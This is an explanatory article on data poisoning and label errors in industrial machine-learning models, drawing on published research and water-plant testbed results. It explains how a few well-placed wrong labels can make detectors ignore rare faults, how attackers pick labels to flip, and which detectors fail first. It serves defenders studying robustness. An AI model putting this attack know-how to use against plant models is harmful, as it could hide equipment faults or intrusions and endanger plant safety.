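# Data poisoning of connected industrial machine learning through a small number of wrong labels

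## What is a self-learning industrial model, and where do its labels come from?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In industry, such models monitor pumps, turbines and waterworks. They predict bearing failures, separate defective parts from sound ones, or raise an alarm when a process deviates from normal. They learn from measurements sent by networked equipment and from the labels attached to those measurements, such as "healthy", "bearing fault" or "normal". A few wrong labels, badly placed, can cause a model to classify a fault or an attack as normal operation.

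Many industrial models are also self-learning, meaning that the plant retrains them, on a schedule or continuously, on data from the running equipment. Each retraining can introduce new wrong labels. Some are deliberate, but many more are probably mistakes, such as a mistyped date.

### From a pump to a model

In a water works, for example, a sensor on a pump's housing turns vibration into an electrical signal, and a transmitter filters, amplifies and standardizes that signal, as IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes. The signal goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the small computer that runs the pump's control loop. A supervisory system above the PLC, usually known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), gathers data from many controllers and displays it to the operators. The plant's database, called the historian, stores sensor readings and equipment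 states over time.

Learning adds a loop to this arrangement. A gateway, a computer at the border of the plant network, passes the stored data to a server in the cloud or to an "edge" machine on site, where a training program fits a new version of the model. The new version then goes back into the plant. False data can enter at each link in this chain. The model may run at several levels, and CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, gives examples at each: small pre-trained models on some modern PLCs, models that search supervisory data for early signs of equipment trouble, and maintenance models that use the historian's records.

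Labels usually take a different route from sensor data. Vibration readings arrive through the PLC and the historian, but the record that a technician found a worn bearing in March sits in a maintenance system that other people keep for other purposes. To make a training example, software has to match the two by machine number and date, and simple recording errors can break the match. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) describes vehicle-fleet records from a Colombian industrial group in which some entries had a device name in place of the licence plate, so the repair no longer matched any vehicle in the registry.

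### What a label is in each use

In fault diagnosis, the label is the condition of the machine at the time of the measurement. Labelling is harder in predictive maintenance because the label depends on something that happens later. In *Filtering Misleading Repair Log Labels to Improve Predictive Maintenance Models*, del Moral, Nowaczyk and Pashami studied 67 hospital sterilizers, each of which typically ran five to ten cycles a day. They labelled the 75 cycles before every component replacement "ALARM" and the 75 cycles before those "SAFE", and estimated that each set covered about fifteen days. For each replacement, all 150 labels came from a single line in the service log, without anyone examining the machine on those days.

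In visual quality inspection, a camera photographs each pump housing as it leaves the line. The label (acceptable, cracked or scratched) comes from an inspector or a later pressure test.

Anomaly detection relies on labels even when nobody writes them down. Normal running is plentiful while faults and attacks are rare and varied, so engineers often choose a normal-only detector, which learns from data they take to be normal and flags whatever departs from it. Somebody has to decide which data counts as normal. They might accept last month's readings, for example, because the month was supposed to be uneventful or because no alarm went off. That decision is an implicit label, and it can be as false as a written one. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven detectors of this type in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* and point out that attack data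 that slips into the normal pool has in effect been labelled "normal".

### Why labels are wrong without an attacker

Operator annotations and alarm logs are mostly wrong about when events start and end. An operator who notes a disturbance at the end of a shift will guess when it began. An alarm records when a reading crossed a limit, but a slowly failing bearing may have been deteriorating for weeks by then. Ozbek and colleagues list missing labels, misaligned event windows and careless merging of exported files as ways that attack periods end up in a "normal" archive. Inspection results can instead be inconsistent. Two inspectors can disagree about a faint scratch, and if the factory tightens its standard in June, the training set contains two definitions of "defective" from then on.

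Repair records are the best documented case. Suppose a technician hears the pump rattle and replaces the bearing, but the rattle came from a loose mounting, and the old bearing later passes every bench test. The log still has the entry "bearing replaced", so a labelling rule like the one for the sterilizers labels two weeks of readings from a sound bearing as signs of coming failure, while the loose mounting gets no label.

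Maintenance engineers call this "no fault found". *Discovering Premature Replacements in Predictive Maintenance Time-to-Event Data*, by Alabdallah, Rögnvaldsson and colleagues, attributes it to poor understanding of the component, unsuitable tests, gaps in workshop training and misreporting. Staff also have good reason to replace parts early where a breakdown is dangerous or expensive, so a plant with good preventive maintenance has few true failures on record and many replacements that look like failures.

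del Moral and colleagues list further doubts about their own log. The date of a replacement does not reveal when the part failed, still less when the fault began. The technician may have misdiagnosed the problem. When several parts went in at once, nobody can tell which of them mattered. Errors of this sort do more harm than a stray wrong label in a set of photographs, since each one mislabels a whole sequence of readings. They are also large in proportion. The sterilizers' first half-year contained only 34 replacements to learn from, so one false entry was about 3 percent of the fault examples. (Ways of filtering out such entries exist, with mixed success.)

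An earlier study of medical equipment, by Sipos and colleagues, could treat the absence of repair entries as a sign that a machine was healthy. That assumption was unsafe for the sterilizers, because hospital staff do some of the maintenance themselves and hospitals can buy service from other companies, so data from a period without repair entries may not be normal.

### SWaT, and how researchers keep score

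Researchers seldom get data from working plants, and much of the evidence on poisoned detectors comes from one testbed. Secure Water Treatment (SWaT) is a scaled-down plant in Singapore that filters five gallons of water a minute in six stages. For *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*, Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) ran it continuously for eleven days and recorded 51 sensors and actuators once a second. They launched no attacks in the first seven days and 36 in the last four, mostly by altering sensor values on their way to the PLCs. They took the labels from their own log of when each attack began and ended.

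These labels are about as clean as labels get, but even they need care. The tanks were empty at the start and the plant needed five to six hours to settle, so about 3 percent of the "normal" week is start-up. *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, a web page by SUTD, the university that runs the testbed, reports that the original normal file also begins with thirty minutes during which staff were draining a tank. A later version omits them. (The same page lists 41 attacks.) One attack falsified a tank level for twelve minutes, and the readings took nearly two hours to settle afterwards. Labels that follow the logged times therefore mark most of that disturbance as normal. For a sister plant, SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)* reports that the team later removed unstable periods from the data and corrected the dates in its table of attacks.

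Tests on such data usually report an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision (P) is the share of alarms that are right, and recall (R) is the share of real events that the detector catches. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A detector that raises 100 alarms, 80 of them right, when there were 160 real events has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 score of about 0.62. Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Attacks make up 12.14 percent of the rows in the version of SWaT that Ozbek and colleagues prepared, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be right almost 88 percent of the time but have an F1 score of 0. A detector that raised an alarm on every row would score about 0.22, which is a useful baseline when a poisoned detector's score falls. Because the F1 score doesn't show whether a detector's errors are missed attacks or false alarms, Ozbek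 and colleagues also report the share of attacks missed.

### Why plants retrain at all

A plant may need to keep retraining its model, even if new data brings new errors, because of concept drift, the gradual change in a process that makes an old model inaccurate. For example, seals wear, the feed water turns colder in winter, and an engineer replaces a valve with a slightly different one. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, cite a test on two recordings of one testbed, made at different times. Drift had made a detector trained on the older recording useless. They also mention an industrial boiler whose model needs retraining because its fuel supply is uneven. CISA lists drift among the risks that operators have to manage, and reduced safety among its consequences.

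Retraining is therefore a necessary repair, but a person or a rule must decide which changes are the new normal and which are the start of a fault, and wear can be either. At some plants, engineers decide this every few months by exporting and checking a batch of historian data. Other plants use software that adds any reading that raised no alarm to the training data.

### Poisoning, evasion and plain error

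A model of the pump can go wrong through four different events, which people often run together.

| Event | Readings | Label | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label error | True | Wrong by accident: a sound bearing goes into the log as faulty | Before training |
| Label flipping | True | Changed on purpose: "bearing fault" becomes "healthy" | Before training |
| Falsified readings accepted as normal | False | Implicit: no alarm went off, so the data counts as normal | Before training |
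| Evasion | False | None involved | After training |

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. This includes label flipping and falsified readings. Honest errors are excluded because there is no adversary, although a training program cannot tell a flipped label from a mistyped one. Research on label noise and research on attacks therefore examine much the same wrong labels under different assumptions. Accidental errors tend to be scattered or to follow working habits, whereas an attacker can place errors where they will do damage.

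Evasion changes a detector's inputs but not its model, so the detector works as well as before once the intruder stops. A poisoned detector remains wrong about every later event of the same type, including unplanned ones, until somebody retrains it on sound data. Evasion is also difficult in a plant. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier results in which an attacker who controlled only some of the sensors found it very hard to do serious physical damage while staying hidden. As an example of what poisoning might achieve instead, they describe a full tank that overflows without an alert while its reported level is low.

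Concern about data poisoning reached industry fairly late. In *Industry 4.0 Intelligence under Attack*, Terziyan, Golovianko and Gryshko (2018) applied data poisoning to "Industry 4.0", the common name for networked and data-driven manufacturing. They warned that attackers were turning from software and hardware to data and trained models. In 2021, Kravchik and colleagues presented what they describe as the first poisoning attacks on neural detectors that retrain while a control system runs.

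### Describing an attacker

Results from different tests are comparable only if we know what attacker each test assumed, beginning with the attacker's goal. An attacker may want the model to miss faults, so that a particular failure or intrusion passes as normal. Another goal is to cause false alarms. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can stop production unnecessarily. An attacker may also want to make the model so unreliable that staff switch it off. NIST classifies targeted errors as integrity violations and a general breakdown as an availability violation.

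The attacker's assumed knowledge varies just as much. Kravchik and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything about the detector, including its learned parameters and retraining schedule, arguing that state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial systems. Ozbek and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the input features and the general design, can access only the training data, and does not optimize the poison against the model. Damage under the first assumption is closer to a worst case. The tests by Ozbek and colleagues also resemble what careless data handling could do without an attacker.

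The poisoning budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker can corrupt. Ozbek and colleagues set it at 1 to 10 percent of the clean training pool. If the attacker adds k examples to a pool of N, the corrupted share of the final set is k/(N + k), so a 10 percent budget makes up 9.09 percent of that set. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts rows, minutes or log entries. At one row a second, 1 percent of SWaT's normal week is about 6,000 rows, or an hour and forty minutes of operation. In the sterilizer data, altering one line in the service log would change 75 "ALARM" labels.

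## How can a few wrong labels change what a model learns?

Training a model means searching for the settings that best fit the labelled examples. A loss function scores each example. The score is near zero if the model's answer agrees with the label, and large if the model confidently gives a different answer. The training program adjusts the settings until the average score is as low as it can make it. *CUPID* (2025), a work on selecting training data for robots, uses the standard formula:

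θ = argmin (1/n) Σ ℓ(zᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the model's settings, n is the number of examples, zᵢ is one example (a measurement with its label) and ℓ is the model's loss on that example. "Argmin" means the settings that give the lowest average loss. The calculation is the same whether or not a label is true.

Every example has the same weight in the average, 1/n, but examples can differ greatly in their influence on the result, so a single wrong label in a thousand may do almost no harm or a great deal. The influence of an example is the change in the model's behaviour if it is left out of training. Measuring this directly would mean retraining the model once for every example, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes as typically infeasible. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, instead estimate it by calculating how the model's settings would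 shift if one example had slightly more weight, then extrapolating to leaving that example out.

An example's influence on a neural network also varies between training runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) stress in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that the same data can yield different models, because training starts from random settings and takes the examples in random order. Some examples drastically change the spread of results across runs without necessarily changing the average. A wrong label might therefore make a model miss a fault after one retraining but cause no trouble after another on the same data.

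### Four labels in a thousand

In this invented example, a plant has 1,000 vibration readings from its pumps. Of these, 982 come from healthy pumps and average 2.0 mm/s, and 18 come from pumps with faulty bearings and average 8.0 mm/s. Someone then relabels four typical faulty readings as healthy, which changes 0.4 percent of all labels.

The simplest model puts the threshold halfway between the two class means, at 5.00 mm/s. After the change, the healthy class has 986 readings with a mean of (982 × 2.0 + 4 × 8.0) / 986, or about 2.02. The faulty mean is still 8.0, so the threshold moves to about 5.01, and the model classifies almost every pump as it did before.

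A decision tree instead sorts readings by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the vibration above 5 mm/s?", until each reading ends up in a group called a leaf. The tree predicts the most common label in that leaf. Suppose that one leaf contains all 18 faulty readings and 12 readings from healthy pumps that vibrated strongly. The tree predicts "faulty" for this leaf, by 18 labels to 12. After the four labels are changed, the leaf has 14 "faulty" labels and 16 "healthy" ones, so the prediction becomes "healthy". If the tree doesn't predict "faulty" for any other leaf, it now misses every bearing fault, including the 14 that are still labelled correctly.

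Each relabelled reading moves one vote from the majority to the minority, so the lead shrinks by two. Three changes would have produced a tie. Reversing the result in a leaf with 18 faulty readings and no healthy ones would have taken ten changes, so wrong labels change a model's output most easily where its classes already overlap. The example assumes that the tree's questions stay the same. A real training program would choose them again using the altered labels, and the result could be better or worse.

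The leaf is a local model because its output depends on 30 nearby readings. Nearest-neighbour methods, which give a new reading the most common label among the most similar old ones, are local in the same way. The class-average model is aggregated. Every reading labelled healthy contributes to one average, so four wrong labels among 986 barely change it.

But averaging protects only the larger class. If somebody instead relabels four typical healthy readings as faulty, the mean of the faulty class falls from 8.0 to about 6.9, because that class has only 18 true faults to outweigh them. The threshold drops to about 4.45, a shift roughly 45 times as large as before, and healthy pumps that vibrate a little more than usual start to cause false alarms.

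### Why rare faults are easy to erase

Because faults are rare, a budget stated as a share of all labels can be misleading. The four changed labels were 0.4 percent of the total but 22 percent of the fault labels. Plain accuracy also hides the damage, as it would on SWaT. Before the change, the tree raised 12 false alarms in 1,000 readings and was right 98.8 percent of the time. Afterwards it missed all 18 faults, and its F1 score fell from 0.75 to 0, but it was still right 98.2 percent of the time.

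A routine comparison against the altered labels would even favour the poisoned tree, which matches 98.6 percent of them, over the original, which matches 98.4 percent.

*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) states that if a class makes up a share β of the examples, misclassifying every example of that class can lower overall accuracy by at most β. In its test on vehicle sounds, trucks were about 3 percent of the data. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car", half a percent of the training set, caused the model to classify 95.7 percent of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 percent. Based on these percentages, the 48 labels would have been about a sixth of the truck labels.

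*Poisoned Acoustics* claims that the limit holds for any model and any attack. This is true for errors on trucks, provided that trucks are equally rare in the test data. But if the changed labels also cause errors on cars, accuracy can fall further and the attack becomes easier to notice.

### Random errors and chosen errors

The four changes did so much damage because they all affected the same leaf. If four of the 1,000 labels had been changed at random, the chance that all four belonged to faulty readings would have been about 1 in 13.5 million.

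Random errors can be far more numerous and still do less harm. Suppose careless record-keeping reverses 20 percent of all labels. On average, the leaf then has 16.8 faulty labels and 13.2 healthy ones, so it still predicts "faulty". The same holds for any error rate below one half, because errors in both directions partly cancel out. With only 30 readings, chance would still reverse the leaf's prediction roughly one time in seven. With 3,000 readings in the same proportions, this would almost never happen.

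Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved a general version of this. They assume a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is right. The measurements arrive honestly, and chance reverses each label independently, always with the same probability η. Their learner simply picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If a rule is wrong about a share d of all readings, it will on average disagree with this share of the labels:

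η + d(1 − 2η)

The right rule has d = 0 and disagrees only with the reversed labels, a share η. Every other rule disagrees with more labels, as long as η is below one half. For instance, if 20 percent of the labels are reversed, the right rule disagrees with 20 percent of them, and a rule that is wrong about a tenth of all readings disagrees with 26 percent. With enough data, the learner will detect this gap of six percentage points. If 45 percent of the labels are reversed, the gap shrinks to one point. The amount of data needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so the learner would need about 36 times as many examples.

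This result is much less reassuring for a plant operator when faults are rare. In the vibration example, a useless rule that labels every reading "healthy" is wrong about only 1.8 percent of them. With 20 percent of labels reversed, that rule disagrees with 21.08 percent of the labels, compared with 20 percent for the right rule. Telling these two rules apart takes about 31 times as much data as rejecting a rule that is wrong about a tenth of the readings.

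Industrial errors are also rarely independent. For instance, one mistaken line in the sterilizers' service log produces a run of wrong labels that do not cancel out. Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can take too much computation to be practical, although they give a fast method for one important family of rules.

Against a deliberate adversary, more data stops helping at a certain point. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, again let chance decide which examples are corrupted, but an adversary with unlimited computing power then replaces each of them with anything at all. The adversary knows the right rule, the distribution of the data and the state of the learning program, and can choose the measurements as well as the labels. The learner has to keep its error below a target ε on faulty and on healthy examples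 separately. Kearns and Li prove that for almost any useful family of rules, this is impossible unless the share of corrupted examples is below

ε / (1 + ε)

For a target error of 10 percent, the limit is about 9.1 percent. For 1 percent, it is just under 1 percent.

The proof constructs two cases that the learner cannot tell apart from its training data. Suppose that one of two vibration patterns, A and B, is a sign of bearing wear and the other is harmless, and that the learner has to find out which. The true sign appears in a tenth of genuine fault examples, and the adversary controls one example in eleven. If A is the true sign, honest examples of it make up 10/11 × 1/10 = 1/11 of the fault data, and the adversary fills the corrupted eleventh with B. If B is the true sign, the adversary fills it with A. In both cases A and B appear equally often among the faults, and the adversary can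 use the same method on the healthy examples. The learner can therefore only guess, however much data it has, and a wrong guess means an error of 10 percent.

This limit applies to even the best possible learner, and an ordinary training program can fail at much lower levels of corruption. The poisoned tree missed every fault when only 0.4 percent of the examples labelled "healthy" were false. Kearns and Li also show that, with enough data, a rule that nearly minimizes disagreements with the training labels will meet the error target ε if the corrupted share is below ε/4, although finding that rule may again take far too long. For a 10 percent error target, a learner can therefore tolerate less than 2.5 percent corruption in principle, but not 9.1 percent.

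A less well-known result in their paper is more worrying for normal-only detectors. If a learner is trained on examples of only one class, the limit of ε/(1 + ε) applies even to random label errors, such as faulty readings that end up in the "normal" data by chance. Angluin and Laird proved that a learner can tolerate random errors in almost half the labels, but their result depends on having examples of both classes to compare.

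The limit is stricter for some families of rules. One example is a detector that defines "normal" as a combination of yes-or-no conditions (this valve open, that pump running). Kearns and Li show that with n possible conditions, the error rate in the training data must stay below ε/(n − 1) for the detector to reach a target error of ε. With 51 conditions, one for each sensor and actuator in SWaT, and a target error of 10 percent, the limit is 0.2 percent. These figures are not predictions, because they describe the worst case over every possible distribution of data, and real detectors make further assumptions about what normal operation looks like.

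Kearns and Li's adversary can corrupt only examples selected by chance, much like an intruder who can alter an occasional message from a sensor. An intruder inside the historian could read the whole archive before choosing which examples to corrupt, which theorists call "nasty" noise. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this extra freedom hardly matters when a fast learning method has to work for any distribution of data. In that setting, any family of rules that can be learned efficiently against the weaker adversary can also be learned efficiently against the stronger one, with the same rate of corruption and almost the same accuracy.

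If the distribution is known and fixed, however, the tolerable error rate can fall by an arbitrarily large factor. Blanc and colleagues prove this with artificial rules built from cryptographic functions, on the standard assumption that such functions are secure. A pump is unlikely to behave like one of these rules, but the proof shows that a method that tolerates randomly placed corruption may not withstand an attacker who picks the targets.

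### The attacker's choice as a two-level problem

Label flipping falls between these theories, since the attacker chooses which labels to change but leaves the measurements alone. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, note that fast learning methods with guarantees against this kind of attack exist only under narrow assumptions about the data. They write the attacker's choice as one optimization problem inside another:

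maximize over u: (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xⱼ, yⱼ)

subject to: w = A(S_u), where u contains exactly p ones

The list u has one entry for each training example, 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 otherwise, and p is the poisoning budget. S_u is the training set after the flips. At the inner level, the defender's training program A minimizes loss on S_u as usual and produces the settings w. At the outer level, the attacker measures the resulting model's loss on n separate examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) with true labels and looks for the flips that maximize it.

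The formula can describe different attackers' goals. An attacker who wants the model to fail generally would average the loss over all examples. An attacker who wants the model to classify one type of bearing fault as healthy would count only the loss on examples of that fault.

The two levels make the problem hard because each flip changes the model and therefore the effect of the other flips. A flip that has no effect alone may complete a majority when combined with three others, as the fourth flip did in the leaf. In principle, the attacker would have to retrain the model for every possible combination of flips. Even in the vibration example, there are about 41 billion ways to choose four labels from 1,000.

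Some labels are also harder or riskier for an attacker to change than others. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) gives each label a cost or risk cᵢ and limits the total cost of the flipped labels instead of their number. In a plant, an entry that three people will read is presumably riskier to falsify than a default value that nobody checks.

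Attackers don't need an exact answer, and published attacks use shortcuts. Defenders can sometimes get an exact answer to the narrower question of whether one particular prediction is safe. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates the smallest number of label flips that would reverse that prediction.

### How chosen flips did in experiments

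Much of the early work on chosen flips concerned support vector machines, which separate two classes by the boundary with the widest possible margin and tolerate some examples on the wrong side. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) is a preliminary study motivated by spam filtering and intrusion detection. It describes an attacker who uses a heuristic to look for the set of flips that most increases the error on separate examples, and proposes a mathematical correction to make the classifier more robust. A year later, Xiao and colleagues found that the corrected classifier coped with random label errors but was still greatly impaired by chosen ones.

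Xiao and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which labels to flip, with the same number of flips allowed for each. The first flipped labels at random. The second flipped those nearest the boundary between the classes, as a careless labeller might do with difficult cases, and the third flipped those furthest from it, where the right answer is obvious. Their own method looked for flipped labels that strongly disagreed with the original classifier but that a retrained classifier could fit. In a first test, they flipped 20 of 100 training labels on artificial data and measured the error on 800 fresh examples. They used a linear classifier, which draws a straight boundary, and one with an RBF (radial basis function) kernel, which can draw a curved one because nearby examples count for more.

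| Data and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight pattern, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Making a fifth of the labels wrong at random had little effect on the straight pattern, but it nearly doubled the RBF classifier's error on the curved one. In three of the four rows, errors on difficult cases did about as little harm as random ones, which is mildly reassuring about inspectors who disagree over a faint scratch. Deliberately chosen label flips did far more harm in all four rows.

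The next experiment used ten public data sets, each with 200 training examples split equally between two classes, and flipped up to 60 labels. Results were averaged over 60 repetitions. On five of the sets, the optimized attack reduced the RBF classifier to guessing, a 50 percent error rate, by flipping fewer than 10 percent of the labels. Random flipping had the same effect on those five sets only at 6.6 to 24 percent of the labels, always more than twice as many as the optimized attack needed. The linear classifier was reduced to guessing only after the attack had flipped between 17 and 44 percent of the labels.

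That is some of the best measured evidence that local models are easier to poison than aggregated ones. According to Xiao and colleagues, examples lie further apart in the space where the RBF classifier works, so each one has more effect on the boundary. More training data made that classifier harder to poison. On one dataset, the share of wrong labels needed rose from 2.9 percent with 100 training examples to 7.8 percent with 300, while for the linear classifier it stayed at about 17 percent.

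The most dramatic figures may overstate the attack's effect, though. On the covtype data set, with 100 training examples, the optimized attack reduced the RBF classifier to guessing by flipping 1.4 percent of the labels. Random flips did the same at 2.5 percent, so the classifier was probably close to guessing already. The dna set, with 300 examples, gives a fairer comparison. On that set, the RBF classifier withstood random flips of up to 46.7 percent of the labels but fell to guessing at 19.2 percent when the attack chose the flips. The linear classifier fell to guessing at about 43 percent with either kind of flip.

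For the linear classifier with 200 examples, flipping the labels of the most obvious cases worked slightly better than the optimized attack on four of the ten sets. An insider who mislabels only the clearest faults might therefore do nearly as much damage as someone with a full mathematical model of the system.

Paudice and colleagues used a more direct attack. It flips each remaining label in turn, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the flip that raises the error most, and then repeats the process. Choosing 20 flips among 100 examples this way takes 1,810 rounds of training, which is quick for a small linear classifier but impractical for a large network. They tested the attack on breast-cancer records, handwritten digits (1 against 7) and spam, using ten random splits of each data set with 100 training examples and 100 validation examples.

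With 20 percent of the labels flipped, the average error rose by a factor of 2.8 on the cancer records, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. They assume an attacker who knows the training data, the features and the learning method, and they call this unrealistic in practice but useful as a worst case. (The paper also tests a defence that relabels suspicious examples.)

Mislabeling 10 or 20 percent of the examples means changing many labels, which would be hard to hide in a well-kept archive. But the attacks in the 2012 and 2018 papers aimed to raise the overall error, and the 2012 tests used classes of equal size. An attacker in a plant may only need the model to classify one rare type of fault as normal. Most of the archive is irrelevant to that classification, so the number of wrong labels only has to be large relative to the number of examples that affect it.

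### Why large networks can memorize wrong labels

A large neural network may have many more adjustable settings than training examples, so it can fit the general pattern and still make an exception for almost any individual reading.

The usual loss for such networks shows why training leads them to do so. This loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. An untrained network gives each label a probability of 50 percent, so each of the 1,000 readings has a loss of 0.69. The four wrong labels account for 0.4 percent of the total loss, and the other 996 labels mostly determine how training changes the network at first.

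Suppose that later in training the network gives a probability of 99 percent to each of the 996 correct labels. Their losses are about 0.01 each, or 10 altogether. The network still classifies the four relabelled readings as faulty and gives their "healthy" labels a probability of 1 percent, so their losses are 4.6 each, or about 18 altogether. Four labels in a thousand now make up almost two thirds of the total loss, and the easiest way to reduce it further is to change the network's output for those four readings.

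A small model often cannot fit the wrong labels without getting other readings wrong. The class-average model, for example, has only one threshold to move. A large network can bend its boundary around each wrong label, leaving a small pocket inside the faulty region where it classifies readings as healthy. A new fault that resembles a relabelled one may fall into that pocket. If the wrong labels are scattered, the pockets are small and most faults fall outside them. But if the wrong labels all belong to the same type of bearing damage, the pockets can merge until the network no longer recognizes that type.

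This also undermines Angluin and Laird's method of picking the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels, which works if the available rules are too simple to fit random errors. If a network can fit every label, including the wrong ones, a perfect score on the training data is no longer evidence that it has learned the true rule. Paudice and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random label errors harmed deep networks.

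Preventing a network from learning any exceptions would be a mistake, because a genuine rare fault looks much like a wrong label in the training data. Both are isolated readings whose labels differ from those around them. A network that did not learn from such readings would be safer from poisoning, but it might also fail to learn from the only two examples of a cracked shaft the plant has recorded.

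The same flexibility makes a more elaborate attack possible, in which the attacker plants a backdoor. This is a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose when a particular trigger appears in its input. Without the trigger, the model works normally. Backdoor attacks usually put the trigger into some of the training images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the labels, leaving every image untouched. A factory that guards its own images but buys its labels from an outside firm would be exposed to this attack. The changed labels need not belong to one class or share one new value, so a search for a single suspicious class could miss them.

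## How few wrong labels are enough in tests on industrial and IoT data?

In some tests on plant data, 1 percent wrong labels was enough to ruin an anomaly detector, while other detectors trained on the same data hardly changed at 10 percent. The best evidence comes from an August 2026 study by Ozbek and colleagues, who labeled recorded attacks on the SWaT water plant as normal in the training data of eleven detectors designed to learn only from normal data.

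### Eleven detectors on one water plant

The researchers corrupted the pool in three ways, each affecting a number of rows equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10 percent of its clean size. Random injection added randomly chosen attack rows. Similarity-targeted injection added the attack rows closest to the average of the normal data. Feature noise added small random errors to some of the normal rows, but no attack rows. They ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. They kept the test data clean, along with the validation data they used to choose each detector's alarm threshold.

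Random injection did the most harm at low budgets. With 1 percent of attack rows passed off as normal, the F1 score fell from 0.876 to 0.398 for LOF, from 0.848 to 0.335 for KNN, from 0.874 to 0.305 for ABOD and from 0.881 to 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. Feature noise had little effect, but the errors were small (typically 0.15 of a sensor's normal spread), so larger or coordinated errors could still do harm.

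| Detector | What makes a reading suspicious | Clean F1 | Attack rows missed when clean | Largest F1 loss in any condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (a neural network for sequences) | The network reconstructs the 30-row window badly | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF (local outlier factor) | Its surroundings are emptier than its neighbours' | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD (angle-based outlier detection) | Its neighbours all lie in one direction | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
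| Autoencoder | The network reconstructs the row badly | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| KNN (k-nearest neighbours) | The fifth-nearest training row is far away | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | It lies outside a boundary around the training rows | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | It breaks the usual relations between sensors | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS (histogram-based outlier score) | Its values are rare, sensor by sensor | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
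| CBLOF (cluster-based local outlier factor) | It is far from the large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | A few random cuts separate it from the rest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD (minimum covariance determinant) | It is far from the centre of the most compact data | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

The five detectors with the best clean scores also had the five largest drops in score, so a plant that chose its detector by a clean test would have chosen a fragile one. In their worst conditions, LOF, KNN and ABOD had F1 scores of 0.20 to 0.22, about the same as a detector that raises an alarm on every row.

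The stable detectors perform worse to begin with. Isolation forest missed 42 percent of attack rows before any contamination. Ozbek and colleagues regard PCA and the one-class SVM as the best compromise. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, compared with more than four minutes for KNN.

### Why neighbour-based detectors fail first

KNN stores its training rows and counts a new reading as normal if the fifth-nearest row is close. Five stored rows from one attack can therefore be enough to hide a later attack that produces similar readings, even if the training data also contains thousands of correctly labelled rows. LOF compares the density of rows around a reading with the density around its 20 nearest neighbours. A handful of attack rows can form a small cluster, and a new reading inside it looks normal because its surroundings are as dense as theirs. ABOD measures the angles between a reading's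 10 nearest neighbours, as seen from that reading. The neighbours of an isolated reading all lie in roughly the same direction, but if attack rows surround the reading, its neighbours lie in every direction and it looks normal.

PCA instead finds the main ways all the sensors vary together, for example that a tank's level rises when its inlet pump runs. It then measures how much of a new reading does not fit these patterns. One attack row in a hundred hardly changes the patterns. HBOS sorts each sensor's values into ten bins and counts the training rows in each. An almost empty bin that gains 1 percent of the rows still has few rows. Isolation forest builds 100 trees from only 256 rows each, so at the 1 percent budget a typical tree would contain two or three attack rows.

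The one-class SVM's stability is harder to explain. It uses the same RBF kernel as the two-class SVMs that were easy to poison in the 2012 label-flipping tests, where single examples had a strong local effect. Here the researchers let the detector leave about 1 percent of its training rows outside the boundary. That may have kept out many of the injected rows at the lowest poisoning level, but it can't explain the stability at 10 percent. How local an RBF model is depends on its settings, so its name alone is a poor guide to its robustness. The same is true of MCD, which is designed to ignore outliers in its training data but lost more than PCA did.

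Autoencoders learn to compress and reconstruct normal readings, and they flag large reconstruction errors as suspicious. If the training data contains attacks, the network learns to reconstruct those as well. The plain autoencoder's score fell gradually to 0.566 at 10 percent random injection, while the LSTM version was already close to its worst score at 1 percent.

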